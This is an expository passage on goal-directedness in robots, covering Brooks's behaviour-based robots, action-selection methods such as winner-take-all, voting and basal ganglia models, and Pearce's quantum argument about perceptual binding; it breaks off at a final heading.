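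The real robot made such trips even when people walked in front of it and it had to squeeze between obstacles. It couldn't detect that its wheels had slipped, so its estimate of its own position drifted. In simulated runs with errors of up to 5% in each turn and movement, the simulated robot missed its goals slightly.

Sonar errors sometimes led Allen to choose a point behind a wall. As the robot approached, the wall's push grew until it cancelled the heading. In the example, this happens one metre from the wall, where a forward arrow of length 1 meets an equal push straight back. Avoid ignored any result that would move the robot for less than a second, so Allen stood still. After a few seconds, Whenlook reset Pathplan and started a search for another corridor. Whenlook had only measured how long the robot had been idle, though an onlooker might say that Allen had realised the place was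 out of reach and given up.

The angle and distance in Pathplan are a represented goal, since they stand for a place and changing them would send Allen somewhere else. But they don't control the whole robot. Avoid changes the route to keep Allen clear of obstacles, regardless of the destination. No part of Allen ranks reaching the far corner against staying clear of the box, and the sum of the arrows determines which way it moves at each step.

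Brooks later said that seemingly goal-directed behaviour in his robots emerges from simpler behaviours that aren't goal-directed. Allen is only a partial example. Its ability to wander without hitting anything fits that description, but the trip doesn't, because one module has a destination and corrects the robot's course towards it.

### Herbert and Genghis

Connell's *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* describes Herbert, a robot "whose only goal is to collect and return empty soda cans". It drove round an ordinary office while people moved about, and took cans from their desks. More than 40 independent behaviours controlled it, running on 24 slow processors. According to Brooks, 15 of them drove the arm, and the behaviours sent each other no messages. Each took in sensor readings and sent its output to a network that selected which commands reached the motors.

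The behaviours coordinated through their effects on the world. One used a laser to find shapes like soda cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm behaviours monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to search without any signal from the first behaviour. Sensors on the hand located the can, and the arm moved until the fingers were on either side of it. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and this made the arm retract.

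None of Herbert's behaviours depended on a message about what should happen next, so a person could put a can straight into its hand and the rest of the sequence would follow. An engineer might have to add a special case to a planning robot to get the same result.

This arrangement can fail in unusual surroundings. Stopped wheels usually meant a can was in front of the robot, and a broken beam usually meant the can was between its fingers. If Herbert had stopped for some other reason, its arm would presumably have started to search an empty desk, and if somebody had held a pencil between its fingers, the hand would presumably have closed on the pencil. Like the goal of Alexander's blue-shooting robot, Herbert's "only goal" was not stored in any one place inside it. Nobody could have made Herbert collect cups by changing one stored value, because the features of a can were built into the laser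 program, the arm's movements and the size of the grip.

Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed one kilogram, extended the method to walking. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes its control system as a series of networks, each of which adds to the previous one without altering it. The layers let Genghis do the following, in order:

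- stand up;
- walk without sensing anything;
- adjust to rough ground by measuring the forces on its legs;
- lift a leg higher when the forces show that it has hit something;
- switch off some of the adjustment to rough ground when its body tilts;
- lift its feet over obstacles that its two whiskers touch;
- walk only when its infrared sensors detect a person;
- swing the legs on one side less far, so that it turns towards a moving source of heat.

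Genghis had no central record of where its body was or how it was oriented. It didn't even have one for each leg, since different parts of the network controlled the separate motors of a single leg. Brooks credits this arrangement for how well the robot coped with rough ground. Genghis's sensors responded to warmth and its direction, so "following people" was an onlooker's description of what it did. Brooks mentions that the people were cooperative, and the robot would probably have lost someone who walked behind a radiator.

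### Legs and arms that need no central plan

Stick insects walk in much the same way as Genghis. Each leg appears to have its own controller, which can move that leg without an overall picture of the body. No central programme seems to direct the movement of each leg or the *gait*, the order in which the six legs step. The legs are joined through the body and the ground, so when one leg pushes, the joints of the others bend, and each controller can respond to the bending of its own joints. A central controller would have to calculate the geometry of all six legs at every step to get the same information.

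Legs under decentralised control can still respond to a shared command. Researchers have simulated an insect whose artificial nerve cells produce several stable gaits. Changing the steady activity of just one cell changes the insect's walking speed, and with it the gait, while the rest of the network controls when each leg steps.

In 2001 German Sumbre, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm with electricity or by touch. A bend travelled from the base of the arm towards the tip, and the arm extended almost exactly as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The arm's own nerves must therefore contain the pattern for a reach. However, the disconnected arm wasn't reaching for anything. The experimenters triggered the movement, and in an intact animal the brain presumably triggers it and sets its direction.

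Engineers have also let such controllers learn. In 2020 Malte Schilling and colleagues trained a simulated six-legged robot by rewarding it for walking, once with a single network for the whole body and once with a separate network for each leg. The robot learned faster and walked better with separate networks, probably because each network had fewer readings to take in and fewer motors to control, and so less to learn by trial and error. This result supports local control for walking, but the researchers chose walking as the aim and rewarded the robot for it, and none of the six networks needed to store that aim.

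In each of these cases, the separate parts determine how to move, while something else, such as a heat source, the brain or an experimenter, determines where to go.

### Whether the purpose has moved into the wiring

In another 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks concluded from his robots that machines of this kind consist of competing behaviours, and that only an observer "imputes a central representation or central control" to them.

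One program from Brooks's group followed moving objects using two unreliable vision routines. One routine tracked a patch in the camera image and often lost it, while the other detected motion and produced many false signals when the robot itself was moving. When one failed, the other took over. Brooks reports that the robot chased a black bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. An onlooker would say that the robot was trying to follow the flamingo, but the program did not represent anything as the same object from one moment to the next.

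Yet Brooks also required, in *Intelligence without Representation*, that a robot be able to maintain several goals, switch between them as circumstances change, and have some purpose in being. In 1986 he had given the example of a robot that inspects railway track and must get off the line when it hears a train, because that matters more than checking the last ten sleepers. His robots are supposed to manage this without a central part that compares the two goals. The layers pursue both goals at the same time, and suppression determines which commands reach the motors.

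The engineer may already have made the comparison for the robot. An engineer who thinks that losing the robot is worse than missing a few sleepers connects the train detector so that its commands suppress those of the inspection module. Brooks accepts something close to this. He says that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's goals even if the robot handles no symbols while it runs, because engineers can use meanings when they design the robot and then compile them away, leaving only the circuit. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, adds that the makers of such robots keep adjusting them until they behave as desired.

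The ranking did come from the engineer, as suspected. But the engineer chose it by comparing outcomes, while the wire only gives one command priority over another. If a train passes on the next track, the robot leaves the line even though the engineer would want it to continue the inspection. If the owner later decides that the inspection is worth the loss of a cheap robot, somebody has to change the circuit. The engineer's goal covered both the inspection and the robot's safety, but the robot received only the responses that suited this goal in the situations the engineer had thought of. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat fits this case too. The robot and its engineers together would adapt if its actions began to have different effects, but the robot alone wouldn't.

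The philosopher Müller thinks the real novelty in Brooks's work is its architecture, which has no central control, and that readers have focused on the wrong claim. Brooks became known for rejecting representation, but Müller points out that Brooks's papers are inconsistent about it. Brooks rejects central control throughout, yet he allows sensor states that represent things, partial models of the world and, in a later robot called Toto, a map.

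That reading fits Allen, which had a represented goal in Pathplan and no module in charge of the rest. Müller goes further and argues that traditional planning robots have no representations either. He says a number in a planner's memory means "the kitchen" only to the programmer, not to the machine. He compares the number to a rock that hangs in the garden of an Australian club, beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. People can use the rock to tell the weather, although the rock doesn't represent the weather to itself.

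The comparison with the rock leaves out the number's effect on the robot. Wetting the rock with a hose doesn't change the weather, but changing the number in the planner makes the robot drive to a different room. That difference is in the machine, not in how people interpret it. It may not be enough for meaning in the sense that concerned Searle, but it does distinguish a robot that stores a destination from Herbert, which had no such number.

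### Tasks that the present scene doesn't settle

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) asked how far this approach could go, in response to Brooks's suggestion that about 97% of what people do needs no concepts. He granted that a surprising amount of skilled activity is *situation-determined*, meaning that what the agent can perceive at each moment is enough to determine what to do.

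His example of a complicated task of this kind is solving a jigsaw puzzle. A player who can't tell which of five pieces fits a gap can try them. The player has to look carefully but doesn't need to think ahead, because a correctly placed piece never has to come out again to make room for others.

Kirsh's argument is that many ordinary tasks lack this property. He lists five sorts:

- tasks that involve predicting what other agents will do;
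- tasks that depend on things beyond the reach of the senses, such as taking precautions against a future danger;
- tasks that require seeing a situation from no particular viewpoint, such as following a new recipe or taking advice;
- tasks that require some problem-solving, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activities that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of language.

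A robot like Herbert might pour and stir tea for guests well enough. But the number of cups depends on how many people are in the other room, and how high to stack the tray depends on the walk to the parlour. The robot can't see the people or the route from the kettle.

Some items on Kirsh's list are weaker than others. Genghis followed people without predicting anything, so dealing with other agents doesn't always require a model of them. Kirsh also moves quickly from the claim that a task needs information that isn't in view to the claim that it needs concepts. By concepts he means the ability to recognise a property that different things share and to think about other things having it. A robot can store information without having concepts in that demanding sense.

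Toto shows how much a robot can do with such storage. Brooks described it in 1990, after Kirsh had finished revising his paper in January 1988. As Toto followed walls and corridors, its program recognised landmarks, and one of a set of identical behaviours came to represent each new landmark. Behaviours for neighbouring landmarks became linked. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, the behaviour for that place became active and the activity spread through the network. The robot could use the activity arriving at each landmark to choose its way, although no part of it held the whole route.

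A robot can pursue a remembered aim without central control. It can probably also accept a simple short-term loss for a later gain. If the only door to a storeroom is at the far end of the corridor, Toto's stored links between places lead it away from the storeroom first, while Allen would have stood against the wall until its idle timer ran out. Unlike Allen, Toto had a stored record of how places connect, and this record was spread over many modules.

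Choosing between different kinds of benefit is harder. Kirsh says Brooks's robots work on "the refrigerator model of desire". The robot opens the door and picks something from what is there to satisfy whichever need is strongest at that moment, hunger or thirst. Kirsh contrasts this with a person who is offered an unpleasant breakfast now or a voucher for a five-course lunch and takes the voucher.

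Suppose a robot must choose between a breakfast that relieves 3 units of hunger now and a voucher that relieves 10 at noon. A module that responds only to present hunger will always choose the breakfast, however much hunger the voucher would relieve later. An engineer could add a module that detects vouchers and suppresses the eating module, but that robot would pass up breakfast even if the voucher had expired yesterday or it needed its strength for a job at eleven. The engineer could add a module for each of these cases, but if ten yes-or-no facts bear on the choice, they can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. A robot that stores estimates of what each option will bring, and compares them, can use the same procedure for all of these combinations.

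Kirsh makes a similar point about repairs. When the standard fixes don't work on a radio, a technician reasons about what could be causing the fault. A robot built from fixed modules could match the technician only if its designer had worked out every answer beforehand and put it into the circuit, in which case the designer would have done the reasoning.

Experience with the robots supports his point that cases are hard to add. In 1990 Brooks wrote that one problem his approach still had to solve was how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively. Herbert had more than three times as many, but they all served one narrow job. Müller reports Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's complaints, in a standard AI textbook, that such robots fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, that their tasks are difficult to change, and that engineers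 find them hard to understand once many modules interact.

According to the textbook, commercial robots therefore used simple reactions only in their lowest layer, with other kinds of control above it. Brooks disliked such mixtures because he thought that adding quick reactions to a planning system improved performance slightly and only postponed the point at which the planner would reach its limits. His criticism is fair if the planner has to keep a complete model of the room, as the early ones did. It is weaker when the upper layer stores only a destination or a short instruction, as Pathplan did in Allen, and the layers below handle the box and the passers-by.

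## How competing behaviours are reduced to one action

Allen's Avoid module could add up the pushes from obstacles and the desired heading because both were directions. Many conflicts can't be settled by adding. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and recharges at a dock in the basement. If one module sends it up to the third floor and another sends it down to the dock, stopping halfway between them is useless. *Action selection* is the process that decides which of the competing behaviours controls the motors.

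In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) set out what a good method should achieve. A behaviour with a slight lead should quickly get full control, the losing behaviours shouldn't disturb the winner's movements, and the robot shouldn't switch back and forth between two closely matched behaviours. Separate parts of the body can have separate competitions, since most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. But something must also rule out bad combinations, such as driving off while the gripper is still putting a parcel down.

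### Fixed priorities and changing urgencies

The simplest method is a fixed priority order, which Brooks wired into his layers. For example, an engineer could let the charging module override the delivery module whenever the battery is below 40%. This is fast and needs no comparison, but the robot would turn back at 39% even if the customer's door was two metres away. Redgrave and colleagues add that the right order becomes hard to work out as the number of behaviours grows.

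*Winner-take-all* selection lets the order change. Each module produces a number for how urgent its behaviour currently is, which Redgrave and colleagues call its *salience*, and the behaviour with the highest number controls the motors. Engineers can build this without a separate component to choose the winner by having each module inhibit all the others in proportion to its own activity. A slightly more active module weakens the others more than they weaken it, so they inhibit it even less, and its lead grows until only it is active.

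Winner-take-all works well when one behaviour is much more urgent than the others, but badly when two are almost equally urgent. For example, a robot might score the urgency of charging as 100 minus its battery percentage and the urgency of delivering as a constant 60. Delivering uses 2 percentage points of charge a minute, charging adds 2, and the robot compares the scores once a minute. At 41%, charging scores 59, so the robot delivers. A minute later the battery is at 39% and charging scores 61, so the robot charges. That brings the battery back to 41%, and the robot keeps switching every minute.

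Redgrave and colleagues call this *dithering*. It is worse if travel takes time. If the nearest customer were three minutes from the dock, the robot would leave at 41%, drive for one minute, turn round at 39%, recharge and set off again, without ever delivering a parcel.

The usual solution is to add a small bonus to the urgency of whatever the robot is already doing. With a bonus of 10, delivering scores 70 while the robot is delivering, so charging takes over only when the battery falls below 30%. Charging then gets the bonus and keeps control of the motors until the battery passes 50%. Ignoring travel time again, different bonuses have the following effects.

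| Bonus | Battery when charging starts | Battery when delivering resumes | Minutes between switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 41% | 1 |
| 10 | 29% | 51% | 11 |
| 20 | 19% | 61% | 21 |
| 40 | never starts | – | – |

Eleven minutes is long enough to reach the customer three minutes away and come back. With a bonus of 40, the robot doesn't recharge in time, because delivering then scores 100 and charging can't score higher before the battery is flat.

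### Adding up votes

In winner-take-all selection, the losing modules have no influence on what the robot does, even when another movement would have suited several modules fairly well. Alternatively, every module can vote for or against each possible movement, and an *arbiter*, a small program that adds up the votes, chooses the movement with the highest total. Suppose the parcel's destination is straight ahead, the dock is far to the left, and a box blocks the direct route.

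| Module | Far left | Slightly left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Go to the dock | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid the box | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The robot goes slightly left, which is neither travelling module's first choice. Voting also avoids the fault in averaging that sent the light-following robot between two lamps. If one module votes for left and another for right, the middle path gets no votes unless some module favours it.

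Compromise works better for steering than for choosing between whole activities. When a robot has two possible destinations, a few votes for turning slightly left don't commit it to either one, so it can still switch back and forth between them as the votes change along the way.

### Maes's spreading activation

None of these methods looks ahead. A robot can't use its module for sanding a board until it is holding the board, so something has to make picking it up more urgent first. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) describes an algorithm that does this without a central planner. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, lists of the facts it is expected to make true and false, and a number called its activation. The agent also has goals with numerical strengths, which in the paper's example are 40 for sanding the board and 90 for spray-painting itself.

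At every step, activation flows into the network from two directions. The current situation activates modules whose conditions hold, and the goals activate modules that could achieve them. Modules also affect each other:

- a module that can't run yet activates those that could make its missing conditions true;
- a module that can run activates those that could follow it;
- every module inhibits those that would undo its conditions.

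The algorithm then scales the activation down so that it doesn't grow without limit. It runs the most active module among those that can run and have passed a threshold, then resets that module's activation to zero.

This example uses made-up numbers and only the goal of sanding. The goal gives the sanding module 40 units of activation. Sanding can't run because the robot isn't holding the board, so the sanding module sends half that amount, 20, to the pick-up module. The board within reach and the empty hand add 10 each, which brings the pick-up module to 40. Both modules are above the threshold of 35, but only picking up can run. Once the robot is holding the board, sanding can run too. The robot does the two actions in the right order, although no part of it stored the sequence as a plan.

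Maes reports that the networks anticipate and plan to some extent, and that they favour an ongoing plan because activation left over from earlier steps still supports it, much like the bonus in the recharging example. A higher threshold gives activation longer to spread, so the agent looks further ahead but acts more slowly. Maes found such settings hard to choose by hand and added a second network of the same kind to adjust them. T. Tyrrell evaluated the method in 1994, and later researchers took his results to show that it works poorly when there are many actions to choose from.

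Maes's agent has represented goals, since changing a goal's strength or content changes what the agent pursues. Its several goals interact only through the activation they send into the network.

### The wiring argument for a central selector

If each of *n* modules inhibits every other, each needs *n* − 1 outgoing links, making *n*(*n* − 1) in all. With a central selector, each module needs two links, one to send its urgency signal and one to receive the result, making 2*n* in all. Ten modules need 90 links in the first design and 20 in the second. An eleventh module adds 20 links to the first and 2 to the second. Redgrave and colleagues take this argument from McFarland and from Snaith and Holland.

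With three modules the two designs need six links each, so a central selector saves links only in larger systems. The saving matters more in a brain, where connections use space and energy, than in a program, where a link may be a line of code. For engineers, a better reason to use a central selector is that they can change one behaviour without upsetting the balance among the others. Redgrave and colleagues also make this point.

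Redgrave and colleagues propose that the *basal ganglia*, a group of connected structures deep in the vertebrate brain, act as a central selector that compares the urgency of competing actions and chooses one. The output cells of the basal ganglia are active most of the time and inhibit the brain areas that produce movement. To select an action, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that action's pathway and keep inhibiting the rest. When researchers used drugs to remove this inhibition from a region that controls turning in rats, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. This shows that the inhibition holds movements back, as the proposal requires, but it doesn't show that the basal ganglia compare urgencies. Redgrave and colleagues also think that much selection happens elsewhere in the brain, without a central selector.

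A central selector of this kind receives a measure of how urgent each behaviour is and selects one. It differs from the central control that Brooks rejected because it needs no map, plan or information about what the behaviours are for.

### What the basal ganglia robots did

In *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (2006), Prescott, Montes González and colleagues connected a computer model of these brain structures to a Khepera, a wheeled robot 6 centimetres across with a gripper. They based the task on the behaviour of hungry rats in an unfamiliar enclosure, which first keep to the walls and later carry food to a corner. The robot's enclosure was 55 centimetres square, with small cylinders for food and lamps marking two "nest" corners. The robot had five behaviours: looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall, and putting the cylinder down.

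The robot computed each salience as a weighted sum. For looking for a cylinder, the formula was

s = −0.12·cylinder − 0.12·gripper − 0.06·fear + 0.45·hunger

where the first two signals are +1 if the robot detects a cylinder nearby or an object in its gripper, and −1 if not. "Fear" and "hunger" are the researchers' names for two numbers between 0 and 1. Fear falls with time spent in the enclosure, and hunger rises until the robot delivers a cylinder. Suppose the robot is beside a wall with an empty gripper and no cylinder in range. With fear at 0.9 and hunger at 0.1, looking for a cylinder scores 0.23 and following the wall scores 0.42. With fear at 0.2 and hunger at 0.8, the scores are 0.59 and 0.27, and the robot leaves the wall.

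The selector turned these saliences into an inhibitory output *y* for each behaviour. The fraction of a behaviour's motor command that reached the motors was

e = 1 − y / 0.169

kept between 0 and 1, where 0.169 is the output when all the saliences are zero. At that level the command is blocked, at half that level the robot carries it out at half strength, and at zero it gets through completely.

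Prescott and colleagues ran five 300-second trials, in which the robot made about seven selections a second. In 84.4% of selections, one behaviour got through fully and the others were blocked. In 9.7% the winner got through only partially, and in 5.9% no behaviour got through. The robot repeatedly found a cylinder, carried it along a wall and put it in a nest corner. On 10.1% of time steps it continued a behaviour although another had a higher salience. Some of this persistence came from feedback inside the model. The researchers also gave some behaviours a "busy signal", a bonus at particular moments. To pick up a cylinder, for example, the robot had to back away to make room for its arm, and it could then no longer detect the cylinder. The bonus kept it from starting a new search.

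These results show that the model can control a whole robot, but they show less about how well it would do without hand-tuning. The researchers chose the weights by hand and adjusted them while watching the robot until it behaved appropriately. The robot's performance depended heavily on those weights. When the researchers next added 0.4 to every salience at every step, in five trials of 120 seconds, the robot didn't complete a single delivery. It kept switching between looking for a cylinder and picking one up, and repeatedly backed away from a cylinder and then pushed it forward without grasping it. A plain winner-take-all selector would still choose the same behaviour from any given set of saliences, because adding the same amount to each doesn't change the differences between them.

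*A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection* (Girard, Cuzin and colleagues, 2003) tests the same model on a task closer to the recharging example. A Lego robot had to "eat" on dark tiles and then "digest" on bright ones to top up a simulated energy store, which would otherwise have run out in under nine minutes. The robot survived for more than an hour in all nine runs with the model and all ten with winner-take-all selection. With winner-take-all, it made up for shorter meals by eating more often.

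When Girard and colleagues added a useless grooming behaviour, the winner-take-all robot dithered between eating and grooming, while the robot with the basal ganglia model could avoid this if its persistence was set properly. But only the robot with the model had a persistence signal, so the comparison is better evidence for persistence than for the rest of the model. They accept that a simple feedback loop could add persistence to winner-take-all selection, but say another mechanism would then be needed to keep the feedback in check. Persistence could also keep their robot trying to eat where there was no food until its energy ran out, so they made the salience of eating depend on the darkness of the floor and the lack of stored food together.

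### Whether a common scale is a unified goal

A selector can compare the urgency of charging with that of delivering only if both are on one scale. Redgrave and colleagues call this scale a "common currency", and *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) represents the tendency to select each action with a single number. Choosing the highest-scoring option does not necessarily give the robot a unified goal, though it may seem to be pursuing as high a score as possible.

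These robots use the numbers to choose which behaviour controls the motors. When looking for a cylinder scores 0.59, the score doesn't estimate how much better off the robot would be with a cylinder, and the robot does nothing to raise it. Behaviours can be scored on one scale without serving a common goal, just as bidders at an auction can use one currency without sharing an aim.

McFarland, who doubted that scientists need goals to study animals, treated animals as cost-based robots in a 1992 article. On this approach, an animal balances many costs, such as hunger, danger and lost time. Its behaviour results from that balance, and no representation of an end state has to steer it.

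The delivery robot's speed is a simple case. Suppose that at speed *v* the penalty for being late is 16/*v* and the penalty for battery use is *v*, in arbitrary units. The total is 10 at a speed of 2, 8 at a speed of 4, and 10 again at a speed of 8. A robot that keeps adjusting its speed in whichever direction lowers the total will settle at 4. The robot doesn't store 4 as a target, though an observer might describe driving at that speed as its goal. If the penalty for battery use doubled, the robot would slow down to about 2.8.

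Trade-offs can therefore replace some represented goals. They seem less able to replace the parcel's address, because the penalty for lateness has to depend on where the parcel is going, and a robot that can deliver to any address must store the current one. McFarland's argument is also weaker as a case against goals in general. A robot that made perfect trade-offs would not need a stored target speed, but it would always choose the option with the lowest total penalty. It would then have one consistent ranking of outcomes, which is a unified goal as defined here, and so would be more unified than before.

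Real selectors may be less consistent. Suppose the robot can carry only one parcel at a time, and three modules vote on each choice between two parcels. One module favours early deadlines, another short distances and the third light parcels. They rank parcels A, B and C as follows.

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A | B | C |
| Distance | B | C | A |
| Weight | C | A | B |

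The deadline and weight modules vote for A over B, the deadline and distance modules vote for B over C, and the distance and weight modules vote for C over A. Each vote has a clear winner, and all the votes count equally, so there is a common scale. But a robot that is holding C and passes B will swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and it could repeat this cycle until its battery runs out.

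No single ranking of the three parcels can produce these choices, because A would have to rank above B, B above C, and C above A. The cycle depends on scores that change with the alternatives. If each parcel had a fixed score, say 7, 5 and 3, the robot would always keep the parcel that scored 7.

Someone could restore consistency by redescribing the outcomes, so that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different things. This is Shah's made-to-measure utility function again, and it would fit any choices. A robot can also change its choice without being inconsistent. If it delivers at 80% charge and recharges at 20%, it may be following one stable preference for delivering as many parcels as possible over the week. In the parcel cycle, though, the robot and the parcels stay the same, and only the pair being compared changes.

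The robot would stop swapping if the parcel in its gripper got one extra vote and the robot kept that parcel in a tie. The extra vote would bring the parcel level with the only one that would otherwise beat it, so the robot would deliver whichever parcel it picked up first. It would act decisively and finish its deliveries, but it would still have no ranking of the three parcels.

People may choose actions in much the same way as robots with competing behaviours. In *GOALIATH*, a theory of human goal-directed behaviour, Hommel (2021) describes action selection as a compromise among criteria that come from biological drives, acquired needs and instructions. The strength of these criteria varies over time. He says this process doesn't guarantee a coherent or rational outcome. If he is right, a robot doesn't need a unified goal to act in the world, though it may use more battery power without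 one.

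## Whether a robot must bind what it perceives into one whole

Once an action selector has given one behaviour control of the motors, such as fetching a cup, the robot still has to reach for the right object. Suppose a table holds a red cup and a blue bowl, and somebody asks for the red cup. The robot's vision program has separate detectors for red, blue, cups and bowls, each of which responds to its feature anywhere in view. All four would respond to this table, and also to a table with a blue cup and a red bowl. If the robot reaches for whatever is red whenever its red and cup detectors both respond, it will pick up the red cup from the first table but the red bowl from the second.

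More objects make the confusion worse. If each object has a different shape and a different colour, three colours can be matched to three shapes in 6 ways, and five colours to five shapes in 120. Detectors of this kind respond identically to every arrangement in each case.

To tell such scenes apart, the robot needs *feature binding*, which joins separately processed features, such as colour and place, into a representation of one object. *Phenomenal binding* joins experiences into one conscious whole. A person looking at the table sees the cup's redness and shape together, and sees the cup and the bowl in a single view. The two kinds of binding are easy to confuse because people normally have both. But a program can store the fact that the red thing is the cup, and that doesn't show whether it experiences anything.

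### How software joins features

The simplest method uses shared location. Each detector maps where it finds its feature, and the program multiplies the maps place by place. With made-up detector readings, the two tables give these results.

| Scene | Place | Red | Cup | Red × cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup, blue bowl | Left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| | Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Blue cup, red bowl | Left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
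| | Right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If the robot reaches only when a product exceeds 0.5, it takes the red cup from the first table and takes nothing from the second. The method works less well when objects overlap. If a red spoon lies in a blue bowl and the maps are coarse, "red" and "bowl" may appear in the same square.

A neural network can use attention instead. It compares a request with a description of each patch of the image, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the descriptions according to those weights. If a request for something red scores 3 against the left patch and 0 against the right, the usual formula gives the left patch a weight of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. The blend is then almost entirely the left patch's description, which includes the cup's shape as well as its colour.

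Engineers can also train a network to sort an image into *object slots*, each of which is a short list of numbers. Over several rounds, the network divides patches of the image among the slots and updates each slot from its patches. During training, the network has to redraw the image from the slots alone, which encourages it to give each object its own slot. A robot can then read the cup's colour, shape and position from one slot. This can fail if there are more objects on the table than slots.

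### Pearce's argument against silicon robots

David Pearce, a philosopher best known for arguing that biotechnology should abolish suffering, has claimed that robots also need to bind what they perceive into one whole. Pearce (2010), in *Quantum computing*, wrote that no classical computer can solve this binding problem, and that even the most sophisticated silicon robots are therefore "lame in a real-world setting". A classical computer is one whose bits are each definitely 0 or 1, like practically every computer in use. He predicted that robots with such computers would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding, or be conscious in any interesting way.

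He gives more of his reasons in an interview with the writer Magnus Vinding, Vinding and Pearce's *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person's experience is unified. Someone watching a football match can see 22 moving players at once.
2. A mind is a physical state and nothing over and above it, so a unified experience must be a unified physical state.
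3. A classical computer is never in such a state, because it consists of separate bits.
4. Animals cope with the world because their experience is unified.
5. Robots with classical computers will therefore cope badly.

Few people deny that experience has some unity. Dennett holds that it has much less than people believe, but the Qualia Computing blog post *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* points out that any amount is enough to raise the binding problem.

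To support his claim about computers, Pearce imagines that every bit carries its own speck of experience. He says the specks would stay separate however fast or complicated the program, so the computer would be a "micro-experiential zombie" with no single subject that has the experiences. Vinding similarly finds it hard to believe that lighthouses exchanging signals across hundreds of kilometres could share a mind. But neurons are also separate cells that exchange signals, so anyone who thinks ordinary neuroscience can explain the mind will take the brain as a counterexample to this reasoning. Pearce accepts that the same problem would arise for neurons if they were classical objects, so he turns to quantum physics.

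The claim about animals is the weakest part. Pearce says that a person who was only a collection of communicating neurons would be helpless, and suggests comparing this to dreamless sleep. But a sleeper also hardly moves and responds to little of what reaches the senses, so sleep doesn't show what losing phenomenal binding alone would do. His 2010 abstract also describes the binding problem as the creation of a unified percept from separately processed features of objects. The robot with multiplied maps has already solved that problem well enough to reach for a cup. The argument moves from what computers can't experience to what robots can't do by using "binding" for both. In the interview, Pearce grants that roboticists can use workarounds, and though he says they are only that, a workaround is enough for a robot that has to bring somebody a cup.

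By 2026 Pearce was making weaker claims about what machines can't do. In a social media post, Pearce (2026) says he is "very cautious about making claims about the upper bounds to zombie intelligence", meaning intelligence without a unified subject of experience. He says he is confident only that AI systems on classical computers will never become such subjects. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, slides for a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) even expects nearly superintelligent machines without minds.

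The slides still call phenomenal binding the "computational superpower" of animal nervous systems, but it is less clear than it was in 2010 what binding achieves. Pearce says it gives animals access to the "empirical realm", by which he means experience, so a robot without binding would lack experience but not necessarily skill. He also believes that *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, is a unified subject. If so, phenomenal binding alone doesn't enable an animal to do very much.

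### The quantum hypothesis and Tegmark's objection

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a single state that combines others, such as spinning up and spinning down. Pearce conjectures that when somebody sees a cat, the neurons that separately register its edges, colour and movement are in a superposition, and that this single state is the experience of the cat. Such neurons are known to fire in synchrony, but Pearce thinks this only restates the mystery of how separate neurons produce one experience, because neurons that fire together are still separate.

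The physicist Max Tegmark objected that such states wouldn't last long enough to matter. A superposition's surroundings scramble it, a process called *decoherence*, and in a warm, wet brain this takes a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less. Pearce accepts that figure. In a passage that BLTC Research's *All At Sea?* quotes at length, Tegmark puts the timescale of speech, thought and movement at between a hundredth of a second and a second. Even the fastest of these processes would take

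10⁻² / 10⁻¹⁵ = 10¹³

or ten trillion times as long as the superposition lasts.

Tegmark also denies that there is a binding problem. A guitar string's vibration belongs to the whole string, and people see an ocean wave as one thing although the water only bobs up and down. He thinks thoughts are probably similar patterns spread across the brain. Pearce replies in *All At Sea?* that the brain has no outside spectator to see the pattern as one thing. He imagines millions of Americans doing a Mexican wave. Someone in an aircraft could see the wave, but no single mind would arise from the participants. If each of them felt a pinprick, nobody would feel the pinpricks combined into one enormous pain.

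That is a fair reply about experience, but it doesn't help with action. A pattern spread over many parts can move an arm whether or not anyone sees it as one thing. A stick insect's six legs produce a gait this way.

His reply about timescales causes him more difficulty. Pearce assumes that experience is what physical things are intrinsically made of. A superposition of neurons must then be an experience however briefly it lasts, and *All At Sea?* adds that this holds whatever the experience's function, if any. But an experience with no function can't be what makes animals effective. A hand takes a substantial fraction of a second to reach a cup, so something has to connect the reach with states that each last a femtosecond. Pearce suggests that a kind of natural selection among quantum states, an idea from the physicist Wojciech Zurek, could produce the slower, more orderly activity that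 neuroscientists observe. He admits that he hasn't derived this.

Pearce says the hypothesis sounds absurd and asks people to believe it only if an experiment confirms it. The experiment would look for interference, the physical signature of a superposition, and check whether its structure matches that of experience. Nobody has yet detected such interference from neurons. *Abandoning functionalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors other physical theories, in which the brain's electromagnetic field unifies experience. Vinding points out that people can doubt that computers are conscious without accepting anything about quantum states.

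### What a capable robot would show

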